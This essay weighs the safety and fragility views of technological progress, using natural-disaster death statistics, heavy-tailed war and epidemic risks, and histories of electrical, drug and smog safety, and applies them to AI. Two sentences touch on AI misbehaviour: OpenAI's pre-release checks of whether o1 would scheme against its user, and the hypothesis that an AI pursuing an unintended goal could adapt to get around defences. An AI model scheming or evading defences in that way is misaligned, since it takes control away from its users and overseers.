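# Does technological progress make civilization safer or more fragile? The dispute and its bearing on AI

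## The two claims and the terms they use

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to make and do. Some technologies, such as vaccines, sewers, weather forecasts and stronger buildings, protect people from dangers that killed their ancestors. Others, such as engines, industrial chemicals, nuclear weapons and shared computer networks, create dangers that earlier societies never faced. Writers disagree about the net effect, and above all about whether people can infer much about what later technologies will do from the long decline in deaths from disease, famine and storms. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has sharpened the disagreement, because companies and governments must decide how fast to build systems whose worst failures nobody has yet seen.

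The first claim, the safety claim, is that technology, wealth and knowledge have made civilization steadily safer and can continue to do so. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, says that "the world overall gets safer over time" and that further progress ought to include further advances in safety. He accepts that inventions bring hazards. In his account, every solution creates a new problem, and the test is whether the new problem is a better one to have and whether people can solve it in turn. For example, deaths per motor vehicle were about twenty times higher in 1913 than they are today. They fell because of seat belts and better brakes, as well as divided highways, licensing and campaigns against drunk driving.

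Crawford grants that fires burned people, drugs poisoned them and smog choked them before anyone solved those problems. He finds this excusable in a world where infections and open flames already killed so many. He says there has since been a shift towards predicting harm and testing products before release, and he expects it to continue.

The opposing view, the fragility claim, holds that some technologies concentrate destructive power or dependence, so that one failure can be catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on destructive power. He suggests that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated by default unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are. He calls technology's cumulative effect so far "overwhelmingly positive" but attributes the absence of a self-inflicted catastrophe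 to luck. He considers his hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should feel confident in rejecting it.

Technology that nobody designed to be dangerous can also cause harm. Colin Dickey's essay *A fault in our design* describes the *Charles Mallory*, a ship that reached Honolulu from San Francisco in February 1853 after only 13 days at sea, with smallpox aboard. Slower voyages had protected the islands because the disease died out before the ships landed. By Dickey's account, the epidemic killed a fifth of Hawaii's population within a year. He too says that technology has mostly made people safer.

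The two camps largely agree about the past but disagree about what to infer from it. Those who think progress makes civilization safer see the historical record as evidence of a general ability to solve problems as they arise. Their critics answer that this record contains only the problems people survived.

### The progress movement

The safety claim has its most organized defenders in the progress movement, or progress studies, a loose community of writers, economists and institutes that studies how material progress happens and argues for more of it. Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute and seven partner organizations are holding the community's third annual conference in Berkeley, California, from October 8 to 11, 2026, and expect about 400 people. Crawford's *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* is the closest thing the community has to a statement of shared beliefs. It defends science,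 technology and industry as means to human well-being rather than as good in themselves. He finished the serialized draft in 2025, and MIT Press is to publish a revised version.

The progress studies movement is politically mixed. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 exchange between Collier and Crawford, compares it with effective altruism, whose members try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Crawford lists among the movement's members libertarian-leaning advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", right-leaning enthusiasts for "American dynamism", campaigners for more housing, reformers of research institutions, and ecomodernists, who look to technology and growth to solve environmental problems. These groups all believe that the world should have more science, technology and economic growth. Many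 of their members also believe that progress has slowed over the last fifty years or so and want to know why.

Many effective altruists work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Crawford thinks they regard progress as nearly unstoppable, so that people can at most gain a decade or two to prepare, whereas his own community regards it as fragile and in need of constant protection. The two groups also treat uncertainty differently. Progress writers tend to invoke Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can honestly put a probability on, and many decline to say how likely an AI catastrophe is. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, replied that the arguments about AI are based on existing systems and concern only the coming years or decades, and that calling the answer unknowable is itself a strong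 claim. Her reply has force because a society that declines to name a probability must still choose how much to spend on protection, and that choice implies a rough number.

Crawford tried to locate the disagreement three years earlier, in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021). He pictured humanity in a car on a highway. People who worry about existential risk and progress writers both want to make the trip, and agree that faster is better as long as the car does not crash. Other passengers are shouting to slow down or turn back, and a few are trying to sabotage the car. People who worry about existential risk want a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates, and might even slow down. Progress writers think the car is already losing speed, and treat steering as important but secondary.

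One respondent answered that it depends on the journey, because tourists on a short holiday lose a lot by driving slowly, but a family moving to a new home for good cares far more about whether it arrives than when. If civilization could last a million years and every year counts equally, a century's delay loses one ten-thousandth of the total, and cutting the chance of early extinction by one percentage point is worth about a hundred times that. The case for growth is stronger if humanity will probably die out within a thousand years or so whatever anyone does, a view the respondent associated with the economist Tyler Cowen. Another respondent denied wanting to stop progress in general, and thought only that faster work in particular fields, such as human-level AI, might do harm.

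In practice the groups often support the same projects for different reasons. Collier's example is far-UVC, a germicidal ultraviolet light. Effective altruists like it as a defence against engineered pandemics, and she correctly guessed that progress writers would like it because ordinary respiratory infections reduce productivity. Crawford told her that he also favours measures that help only against rare disasters, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses. The sponsors of the 2026 conference include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Collier described as the biggest funder in effective altruism. One of the conference's three tracks is "Security & Resilience".

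### Robustness, resilience and fragility

Both camps often use the word "resilience", which covers several things. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that co-hosts the conference, uses it for society's ability to "withstand and recover from" disruption by AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by the founders of STABL, a new research non-profit, calls it the most neglected defence against AI risks. But a society can be able to withstand disruption without being able to recover from it, or the reverse.

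Robustness is the capacity to take a shock without great loss of life or function. For example, a house with water pipes buried below the frost line still has running water after a week of hard frost. Resilience is the capacity to recover and adapt after a shock, including one nobody foresaw. A neighbour whose shallow pipes burst is resilient if she can find the stopcock, pay a plumber from savings and stay with her sister for a few days. Unlike buried pipes, her savings and her sister would help just as much after a fire or a lost job.

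Fragility is a system's tendency to suffer disproportionate damage from a shock. A plan that allows four minutes to change to the last train is fragile, because a three-minute delay does no harm but a five-minute delay leaves the traveler stranded for the night. Efficiency often produces fragility in this way, because spare time and spare stock look wasteful when nothing goes wrong.

A single point of failure is one component, supplier, system or actor whose failure or misuse brings down much of what depends on it. Many people now carry one, a phone that holds their tickets, bank card, house key and maps. Each function works better than the paper or metal it replaced, but dropping the phone can disable them all at once.

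Tail risk is the risk from events that are too rare to show up in an ordinary record but large enough to account for most of the expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-3,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $100 a year, but nearly every year passes without a fire, so thirty years without one would be a poor reason to cancel the insurance.

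A society can become more fragile while the hazard itself stays the same. In September 1859 a huge eruption from the Sun, known as the Carrington Event, lit auroras as far south as Honolulu but did little harm beyond disturbing telegraph wires. A storm of equal strength today could overheat the large transformers on which power grids depend, and Dickey cites a 2008 National Research Council report that estimated recovery in the United States would take four to ten years. The estimate is for a severe case, and no modern grid has faced a storm of that size. A fragile system can also recover quickly. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost and regained more than 600 points within minutes, in a crash that Dickey blames on a faulty trading algorithm.

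### Why both claims can be true

Imagine two periods in history. Every number in the table is invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Invented figures | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year from ordinary disasters | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Yearly chance of an event that kills a billion people | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths per year from that event | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
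| Expected deaths per year in total | 600,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Chance that a century passes without the event | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The third row multiplies a billion deaths by the yearly chance, and the last row raises the chance of a year without such a catastrophe to the hundredth power, assuming that chance stays constant. In the later period, ordinary disasters kill 5 million people per century, down from 50 million, and nothing worse happens in about nine centuries out of ten. A statistician who lived through one of those centuries would report a great success, even though the expected toll has risen by three quarters.

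A small rise in the chance of the rare event is enough to produce this. The tenfold fall in ordinary deaths saves 450,000 lives a year, but a rise of 0.045 percentage points in the yearly chance of the billion-death event cancels that gain. Once that chance passes 0.055%, or about one in 1,800, the later period is more dangerous on average.

A progress writer can fairly object that the example assumes its conclusion, because it stipulates that technology raises the chance of the great disaster. Perhaps better vaccines and earlier warnings cut it instead. If the chance fell tenfold, to 0.001%, the expected toll would drop to 60,000 a year, about a seventeenth of the figure in the table. But a century without the disaster would tell us almost nothing about whether technology had cut the risk or raised it. Such a century has a 99.9% chance of happening if technology cuts the risk this much,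 and a 90.5% chance if technology raises it as in the example. A person who began the century thinking the two equally likely should therefore end it at roughly 52 to 48 in favour of the lower risk.

Expected deaths are also an incomplete measure, because a billion deaths in one year count the same as a billion spread over many centuries. Losing a billion people in one year would also destroy many of the people and institutions that survivors would need to recover.

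### Questions for the historical cases

If the death toll cannot settle the argument, the evidence has to come from how particular dangers arose and how people dealt with them. One question is whether the first failure was survivable, because people can learn from an accident only if some of them survive it. Early cars killed people a few at a time, so engineers and lawmakers had decades to study the wrecks. A failure that struck everywhere at once would not give them that time.

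It also matters whether people had warning. The warning can come from a smaller accident or from theory, as when biologists paused certain genetic engineering experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safety rules before any disaster had happened. People also forget warnings. Dickey points out that deaths from whooping cough in the United States fell from 1,100 in 1950 to six in 1995, but reported cases then rose from about 5,100 in 1995 to more than 48,000 in 2013. He links the resurgence to parents who no longer remembered the disease and turned away from vaccines.

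Another question is whether defences kept up with dangers, and at what cost. When the danger comes from a human attacker, the answer depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more at given levels of spending on each side. A defence that eventually works may still arrive too late for the people who needed it in the first year.

The last question is whether the answer carries over to AI. Attackers, unlike floods, change method when a defender closes one route, and new software can reach millions of machines within hours. Crawford sees continuity with earlier technologies, and likens the outside groups that test AI models to Underwriters' Laboratories, the American organization that made electrical goods safe by testing them. The comparison holds as long as the hazard behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use, which a faulty toaster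 does but an AI system might not. OpenAI's tests of its o1 model before release included checks on whether the model would scheme against its user in pursuit of a conflicting goal.

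## Deaths from natural disasters since 1900

Earthquakes, storms, floods and droughts kill far fewer people than they did a century ago, and this is the strongest evidence that civilization has become more robust. Most of the figures come from EM-DAT, a database of disasters since 1900 that a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium has maintained since 1988. Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters*, by Hannah Ritchie and her colleagues, calculates from this database that the death rate has fallen by more than 90% in a century. The number of deaths has also fallen substantially, even though the world's population has quadrupled. Ritchie and her colleagues see no sign that the hazards have weakened, and they attribute the decline to better protection.

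The table uses decade averages from Our World in Data, as reported in *Natural disaster death rates fell by over 90% in the last century* (Gresser, 2023). The last column shows deaths divided by world population at the time.

| Period | Deaths per year | World population | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 524,000 | 2 billion | 26 |
| 1970s | 99,000 | 4 billion | 2.5 |
| 2010s | 45,000 | 7.3 billion | 0.6 |
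| 2025 alone | 16,607 | 8.2 billion | 0.2 |

The 2025 count, from EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), makes the trend look better than it is, because no disaster that year approached the scale of the 2010 earthquake in Haiti and the database was still missing many heat deaths. The average for 2005 to 2024 was 57,429 deaths a year.

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, measured deaths per person exposed, since total deaths could fall merely because storms happened to strike emptier places. They used the reinsurer Munich Re's records of 16,412 weather disasters between 1980 and 2016. Because the records do not show the true area affected, the two researchers counted the population within a circle around each disaster's centre, repeating the calculation for radii of 50, 100, 200 and 400 kilometres. Deaths per person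 exposed fell about 6.5-fold between 1980–89 and 2007–16, and economic losses fell nearly fivefold as a share of the output exposed.

Safety improved most for people in poorer countries, but they remain much less safe. In 2007–16 their death rate was still 4.4 times that of people in richer countries, and nine times as high for coastal floods and windstorms. Formetta and Feyen also found that the improvement had slowed. The absolute number of deaths showed no significant trend over the period they studied, because more people were living in dangerous places while the average risk to each person fell.

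### Food, forecasts and buildings

Most of the fall in deaths over the century came from the near-disappearance of mass famine. According to Gresser, drought and the famines that followed killed 472,400 people a year in the 1920s and 2,012 a year in the 2010s, which accounts for about 98% of the fall in total disaster deaths between the two decades. Farmers now grow much more food, and regions that lose a harvest can buy food from elsewhere. Politics also mattered. Ritchie points out in Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024) that famines are rare in well-functioning democracies.

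Medicine helped reduce deaths because hungry and displaced people die largely of infections. When cholera spread among refugees in the Indian border town of Bangaon in 1971, a team under the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis gave patients a cheap solution of sugar, salt and water to drink. The share of patients who died fell from about 30% to under 4%.

Forecasts and warnings account for much of the fall in deaths from storms. A four-day forecast today is as accurate as a one-day forecast was 30 years ago, which gives people more time to leave. Nobody can forecast earthquakes this way, so protection from them depends mainly on buildings. The Great Kanto earthquake of 1923 killed more than 105,000 people in and around Tokyo through fire and collapsing houses. A far stronger earthquake off Japan's north-east coast in 2011 left about 18,000 people dead or missing, most of them in the tsunami. However,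 the 2011 earthquake struck much farther from Tokyo, so building codes explain only part of the difference.

Bangladesh is the best-known success, and it was poor when its cyclone deaths began to fall. Single cyclones killed more than 300,000 people there in 1970, 15,000 in 1985 and 140,000 in 1991. In 2020 Cyclone Amphan, one of the strongest storms on record in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 there. By then the government and the Red Crescent had trained volunteers to carry warnings from village to village and had built shelters along the coast. Coastal communities also practised evacuation and planted mangroves to absorb the waves.

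Comparing 300,000 deaths with 26 exaggerates the gain, because Amphan made landfall in India, where it killed 98 people in West Bengal. Cyclone Sidr is a fairer comparison because it hit the Bangladeshi coast directly, in 2007. It killed about 3,400 people, roughly a hundredth of the 1970 toll, even though the country's population had doubled since then.

The next year Cyclone Nargis killed 140,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar. Indian forecasters had warned Myanmar's military government, which did little to evacuate the delta and then held up foreign aid. Myanmar had access to the same science as Bangladesh but had not built a similar organization to use it.

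### Wealth and knowledge as general defences

Progress writers argue from records like these that if wealth and knowledge cut deaths from hazards as different as drought, flood and earthquake, they may also protect people against unforeseen dangers.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience. Anticipation works well when people know which danger is coming and what will stop it. When they do not, they may spend heavily against the wrong danger. Resilience relies on savings, skills and spare capacity, which people can use to deal with whatever happens.

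Wildavsky therefore opposed what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a new technology until someone has shown it to be harmless. He thought this rule would block safer products along with dangerous ones and slow the growth of wealth. He regarded wealth as a protection because richer people live longer and recover more easily from misfortune.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin had argued, with nuclear power in mind, that people should rely on trial and error only if they have good reason to expect the errors to be small. Wildavsky favoured many small trials, so that mistakes would show up before they became large. This approach works only for dangers that appear on a small scale first.

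The physicist David Deutsch argues more broadly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can bring about any physical change the laws of nature permit, if they have the right knowledge. He defines wealth as the range of physical changes people can make. A society that knows more therefore has more ways to respond to a surprise. For example, nobody could have detected a dangerous asteroid a thousand years ago, let alone deflected it, and the knowledge that now makes both conceivable came mostly from work on other things.

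Deutsch concludes that societies must be able to fix problems as well as avoid them, because they cannot foresee every problem. He thinks halting progress out of caution is itself dangerous, since it leaves people exposed to everything they have not yet learned to handle. He answers the fear that malicious people will use new knowledge by arguing that open societies can learn faster than their enemies because they correct their mistakes.

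Deutsch does not claim that people will solve every problem in time, and his argument gives no reason to think they will. A smallpox vaccine was physically possible throughout the centuries when smallpox killed people. When a danger arrives suddenly, it matters how long the solution takes, and a general theory of knowledge cannot predict that.

The disaster record also supports the broader conclusion less directly than it seems to. Cyclone warnings and earthquake building codes are anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, because people knew what kind of danger was coming and roughly where. The decline of famine is better evidence for general capacity, since nobody built railways and grain markets to deal with one particular drought.

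Japan's 2011 tsunami overtopped sea walls that engineers had designed for smaller waves. In the city of Kamaishi, where teachers had taught children not to trust the official hazard maps, nearly 3,000 pupils survived. Some had run past their assigned refuge to higher ground.

Even the protection against famine depends on harvests failing in only a few places at a time. The eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 ruined crops in both Europe and North America the following year. An eruption of that size today could reduce harvests in several exporting countries at once, giving each a strong reason to keep its grain. Russia banned grain exports in 2010 after a heatwave and drought in that country alone.

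### Missing records and a few enormous events

EM-DAT's researchers label data from before 2000 "Historic" and advise caution about trends in it, as Ritchie and Pablo Rosado explain in Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?*. People in the early twentieth century recorded mainly the largest disasters. The database also omits many later ones. According to In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, it lists 97 disasters in Colombia between 1971 and 2002, while a database of local events lists more than 19,000, most of them too small to meet EM-DAT's definition. If early records miss deaths, the true decline is larger than the table suggests, so these gaps do not weaken the safety claim.

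Heat deaths are a more serious problem when interpreting the recent figures. ReliefWeb's *2024 Disasters in Numbers* gives EM-DAT's first count for 2024 as 16,753 deaths from all disasters. EM-DAT's later figure for heatwaves alone that year was 66,825, according to *Climate change fuels disasters but deaths don't add up*, an analysis by the news agency AFP in The Standard. Much of the apparent rise in heat deaths since 2022 comes from better European data.

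The *Lancet* Countdown, a research programme on climate and health, uses statistical models instead of disaster reports. It estimates 546,000 heat-related deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, up 63% from the 1990s. Part of the increase comes from the growing number of old people. The estimate is higher than the average yearly death toll from all recorded disasters in the 1920s, but the two numbers are not comparable, because nobody estimated heat deaths this way a century ago. The claim that the world has become much safer from natural hazards is well supported for hunger, floods and storms, but much less so for heat.

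Some of the deadliest disasters in the early record had political as well as natural causes. Good Good Good's *Global death tolls from natural disasters have actually plummeted* cites 2.7 million deaths in China's floods of 1931 and 1.9 million in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had no exceptional shortage of food in 1943, and that people starved because wartime food prices had risen beyond what rural labourers could afford. If he is right, part of the later fall in deaths is due to peace and better government.

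The counts also leave out most of the century's worst famine. China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collectivization and industrialization, led to a famine between 1959 and 1961 that killed tens of millions of people by most estimates. According to Inquirer's *Climate-related deaths are strongly declining*, weather disasters killed an average of 168,000 people a year worldwide in the 1960s, or only about 1.7 million over the decade. A chart of natural disasters excludes the missing famine deaths because a government with modern means of control caused them.

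A few events can also account for most of the difference between decades. AFP found that storms killed 184,237 people in the decade before 2015 and 36,652 from 2015 to 2025, a fall of 80%. Cyclone Nargis caused about 140,000 of the earlier deaths. Excluding Nargis, deaths fell 17%, from about 44,000 to 37,000.

The choice of starting year matters for the same reason. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2025), in *Congratulations World!*, estimated that extreme weather killed fewer than 0.8 people per million in 2025, compared with more than 80 in 1970. But the great Bangladesh cyclone struck in 1970, and by 1980 the rate was already about 3. Pielke grants that luck plays a part, since the rate jumped to about 21 in 2008.

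Formetta and Feyen limited the influence of such events by using each year's median death rate, the middle rate when disasters are ranked from mildest to deadliest. Their result therefore describes a typical disaster and is weak evidence about the worst ones. Better recording of small, mild events could also have lowered the median over time. B. B. Cael, a geophysicist, has since studied nearly 2,000 of the deadliest floods, storms and temperature extremes since 1988. According to the University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*, he found both progress and growing risk.

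### Heavy tails in wars and epidemics

A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large events dominate the total. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined wars over the past two thousand years. They found that the chance of a war killing more than x people falls off roughly as x raised to the power −α. If α is less than 1, the average of such a distribution is infinite. Wars cannot kill more people than are alive, so they built that limit into their method. The average they calculated for large wars was still considerably higher than the average in the historical record.

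A hypothetical case shows how a record can mislead in this way. Suppose that α is 0.5, so that a catastrophe 100 times larger is only ten times rarer, and that catastrophes can kill between 1,000 and a billion people. The true average is then a million deaths per catastrophe. About two-thirds of that average comes from events that kill more than 100 million people, but four out of five records of 100 events would contain no event that large. Even if every death were counted correctly, the average in those records would be about 316,000 deaths per event, less than a third of the true figure.

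Cirillo and Taleb also found no clear trend in the intervals between large wars, and concluded that the absence of a world war since 1945 is not good evidence that war is declining. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, reached a similar result for wars between states in a 2018 study. He estimated that the relative peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance. These tests would miss a real but recent improvement, so they don't settle whether war is declining. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb found heavy tails in the death tolls of epidemics over the last 2,500 years.

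The gains against famine and storms are still real, and they can be explained without a trend line because we know how grain shipments and evacuations save lives. The heavy-tail results cast doubt on the further inference that a falling yearly toll means a falling risk of the very worst events.

### Pinker's extension to existential threats

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker presents falling deaths from disasters and accidents as part of a long record of progress, and then devotes a chapter to existential threats. He argues that technology is humanity's best hope against natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. On threats that people create, he argues that engineers habitually test what they build, and that destroying a civilization would be difficult because a plotter would need rare skill, reliable helpers and good luck, and would have to avoid being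 caught.

Pinker points to predicted disasters that never happened, such as the computer failures many people feared at the start of 2000. He takes nuclear war and climate change seriously, but thinks a constant stream of imagined catastrophes makes people fatalistic and distracts them from these real dangers.

Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, published a detailed critique of the chapter in 2018. Torres accused Pinker of taking quotations out of context and of misrepresenting the people who study existential risk as pessimists about technology. Many of them, including Bostrom, expect enormous benefits from technology and want to prevent a catastrophe partly because those benefits would be lost.

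Torres's critique does more to correct Pinker's account of his opponents than to show that a catastrophe is likely, but Pinker's charts do not show that one is unlikely. His case depends on the claims about engineers and plotters, and a fall in flood deaths is not evidence for either claim. In reply to a related criticism from Taleb, Pinker said that he never treated past declines as a guarantee and that his argument rests on causes such as trade and democracy. For existential threats, the dispute therefore depends on whether the same causes would restrain the new dangers.

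### What the record implies for AI

AI is already helping with natural hazards. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning forecast model alongside its physics-based one since 2025. Cheap, accurate forecasts could do a lot of good because about a third of the world, mostly in the poorest countries, still has no early warning system.

General defences such as stored food, working hospitals and practised evacuation plans would also help to some extent after a blackout caused by an AI system, as they do after a storm, provided that the same failure did not disable them. The contrast between Bangladesh and Myanmar is relevant to AI too, because a warning about a dangerous system protects people only if some institution is ready to act on it.

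The fall in deaths itself is much weaker evidence about AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's survival for about 200,000 years to calculate in 2019 that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. People have no comparable history with advanced AI from which to calculate such a limit.

Natural hazards also do not adapt to people's defences. A shelter that works in one cyclone will probably work in the next of the same strength, so Bangladeshis could improve the same defences for fifty years. Human attackers change their methods to get around defences, and an AI system that pursued a goal its operators did not intend might do the same.

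## Electrical fires, unsafe drugs and smog

Floods and earthquakes are older than civilization, but electrical fires began when people wired their buildings. The claim that progress makes civilization safer is much stronger if progress also fixes the problems it creates, and Crawford tries to show in the fifth chapter of his manifesto that it does. His main cases are electrical fires, poisonous medicines and smog from car exhaust. He complains that people tell these histories as if technology caused the problems and activists and lawmakers solved them, and he argues that scientists and engineers did much of that work.

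Crawford concludes that health and safety are part of progress. A new drug is worth having because it makes people healthier, so testing whether it poisons them serves the same purpose as inventing it. Tests delay new drugs, but Crawford does not count that as slower progress, because he judges progress by people's health and not by the number of drugs on sale. He calls his attitude solutionism, which means fully admitting problems and then working to solve them, whether with inventions, laws or training courses. His conclusion is partly true by definition, and counting safety as progress does not ensure that anyone will find the next remedy in time, so his case depends on what happened in the histories.

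### Underwriters' Laboratories

In the early 1890s, American fire insurers were losing unusual amounts of money on the buildings they thought safest, according to *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (1916), Harry Chase Brearley's history of their trade association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters. They wondered about arson, but one member told a meeting that "we cannot assume that the most reputable merchants have all at once become criminals". He blamed electricity. Many people had expected electric light to prevent fires because it replaced oil lamps and gas flames, but wires, motors and trolley cars also started fires, some of them behind walls or under floors.

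The insurers' electrical inspectors held an emergency meeting in August 1892, which led to a first code of rules for installing electrical equipment. The following May, Heald, a former president of the National Board, reminded his colleagues that kerosene had caused their worst fires when it was new, in the 1850s. They had gradually learned how it behaved and then written rules for using it safely. He expected them to do the same for electricity once scientists had experimented for long enough.

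Insurers had traditionally insured a building as they found it and charged enough to cover the risk. Now they offered much lower rates to owners who made their buildings safer, so they needed to know exactly what made a building dangerous.

The National Board's Electrical Bureau collected reports on individual fires. In one, two electric irons left on at a tailoring business set fire to the tables around midnight. In another, a trolley car's contact wheel jumped off its wire and pushed a telephone line against the power line, which started fires at two telephones. A blown fuse in a cotton mill threw molten metal into some bagging. These reports suggested remedies such as enclosing fuses and keeping power lines away from telephone wires.

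Electrical, insurance and architectural associations then agreed on common rules, which the National Board of Fire Underwriters published as the *National Electrical Code* of 1897. By April 1901, 125 city governments were enforcing the code.

But rules for wiring a building did not tell a buyer whether a particular lamp or cable was safe. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, had suggested a testing laboratory to insurers in Boston, who turned him down. In 1893 he went to Chicago to inspect the electrical installations at the World's Fair. President Grover Cleveland switched on 100,000 bulbs there, according to ULSE, which now publishes UL's standards. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair had no major electrical fire. Merrill did his first tests in a room above the horses of an insurance fire patrol, with one helper, a clerk and about $350 worth of equipment.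 His laboratory became Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. in 1901, sponsored by the fire insurers.

UL's engineers bent and stretched wires, measured their copper and rubber, and soaked them in water to see whether current leaked. They also tested for misuse by careless people and mischievous children. They stood one toaster, which its manufacturer planned to sell for ten cents, on a pine board with a sheet of asbestos in place of the bread, and it was in flames within six minutes.

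In 1906 Merrill began issuing labels so that buyers could recognize a product that had passed. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the idea partly to a 1903 fire that killed about 600 people, after which Merrill was struck by how easily sellers could market worthless fire-protection products. UL's inspectors visited factories and bought goods on the open market instead of relying on samples from the makers. One manufacturer thought the visits unnecessary because his own rules were stricter than UL's. The inspectors found that none of his staff was rejecting defective goods, and he took three years to fix his plants.

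Dealers would pay more for electrical goods with the UL label. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, they bid a case of electrical receptacles up to ten dollars per hundred because the auctioneer said UL had approved them. When the buyer found that this was untrue, the auctioneer had to sell them again and got only four dollars per hundred.

Electrical fires were still increasing eight years after the first code. An insurance journal counted 121 in 1890, with losses of $1.25 million, and 750 in 1900, with losses of $6.43 million. Both counts were far too low, since the Electrical Bureau listed 2,650 electrical fires in the year to April 1900. People were installing electricity faster than they were learning to use it safely.

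As evidence of UL's success, Crawford notes that by 1923 it had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year. Those figures don't show how many fires the testing prevented. His better evidence is that arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances do, though building codes and circuit breakers also helped bring that about.

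### Poisonous medicines and smog

In some of the first American toxicity tests, from 1902, twelve young male volunteers ate food containing large amounts of preservatives such as borax and formaldehyde. Researchers recorded the weight, pulse and symptoms of the men, who were nicknamed the Poison Squad. These tests gave only a rough idea of the harmful dose. In 1937 a toxic preparation of a new drug killed more than 100 people before officials could track down the remaining supplies. The next year Congress required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them.

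The law did not specify how to do the tests. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent about two decades working out methods and published guidelines in 1959. They recommended testing on at least three animal species, one of them not a rodent, and for long studies using at least 15 to 20 rats of each sex and six dogs at every dose. Researchers were to compare drugs by the dose that killed half the animals, because repeated experiments reproduced that number most reliably. If results differed greatly between species and nobody knew which was most like humans, researchers were to assume that people were as vulnerable as the most sensitive animal. Drugs for regular use needed six months of study in dogs and a year in rats.

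Safety tests can miss harms they were not designed to detect. While the FDA was finishing its guidelines, doctors in Europe were prescribing the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. Companies did not then routinely test drugs for harm to the foetus. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up approval while she asked for better evidence of safety.

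Smog took even longer to deal with. Southern California had it by the 1930s, and in 1943 Los Angeles residents complained of weeping, coughing and smarting eyes. In 1954 Eugene Houdry, an engineer who had helped develop methods for refining petrol, demonstrated a small box of coated ceramic rods that turned polluting gases into carbon dioxide and water vapour. The coating contained platinum, a catalyst, which made the gases react without being used up itself. Catalytic converters in cars work on the same principle, but did not become standard equipment until 1975.

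The first converters removed carbon monoxide and unburned fuel but not nitrogen oxides. Burning off the first two pollutants takes plenty of oxygen, but nitrogen oxides break down well only when there is very little. Engineers solved this problem by adding an oxygen sensor and an electronic control that kept the mixture of air and fuel at the one point where both reactions worked well. With this system, introduced in 1981, new cars gave off 96% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than cars of the 1960s, and 76% less nitrogen oxide.

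Crawford treats the converter mainly as an engineering achievement, and it was a difficult one. But he also says that manufacturers began their intensive research when California and the federal government passed laws demanding drastic cuts in emissions. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, a case they settled without admitting guilt. The engineers' skill mattered, but for years their employers had little reason to use it.

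### Testing before the accident

In each of these histories, people came to harm before anyone found a remedy. Crawford contrasts them with recent technologies whose makers looked for problems first. When he wrote, Waymo's driverless taxis had not caused any deaths, and an insurance study found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. The claims are good evidence because minor crashes are common. The absence of deaths was much weaker evidence, because at the usual American rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, the study's 25 million miles would have involved only about a third of a death on average.

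His other example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The scientists sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and agreed on precautions for each level, and the US National Institutes of Health based its official guidelines on their work. Scientists met again in 2015 to discuss the gene-editing tool CRISPR and strongly discouraged anyone from using it to create genetically altered children. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done so. Voluntary agreements restrain only people who choose to follow them, which is usually enough when one person who ignores them cannot do much damage.

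In his essay *Draft for comment: Towards a philosophy of safety*, Crawford concedes that as technology increases people's power, it also increases the harm they can do. Nuclear weapons made total war much more dangerous, he writes, and engineered pandemics or rogue AI may be far more dangerous still. He concludes that people must anticipate more risks instead of waiting for accidents to reveal them.

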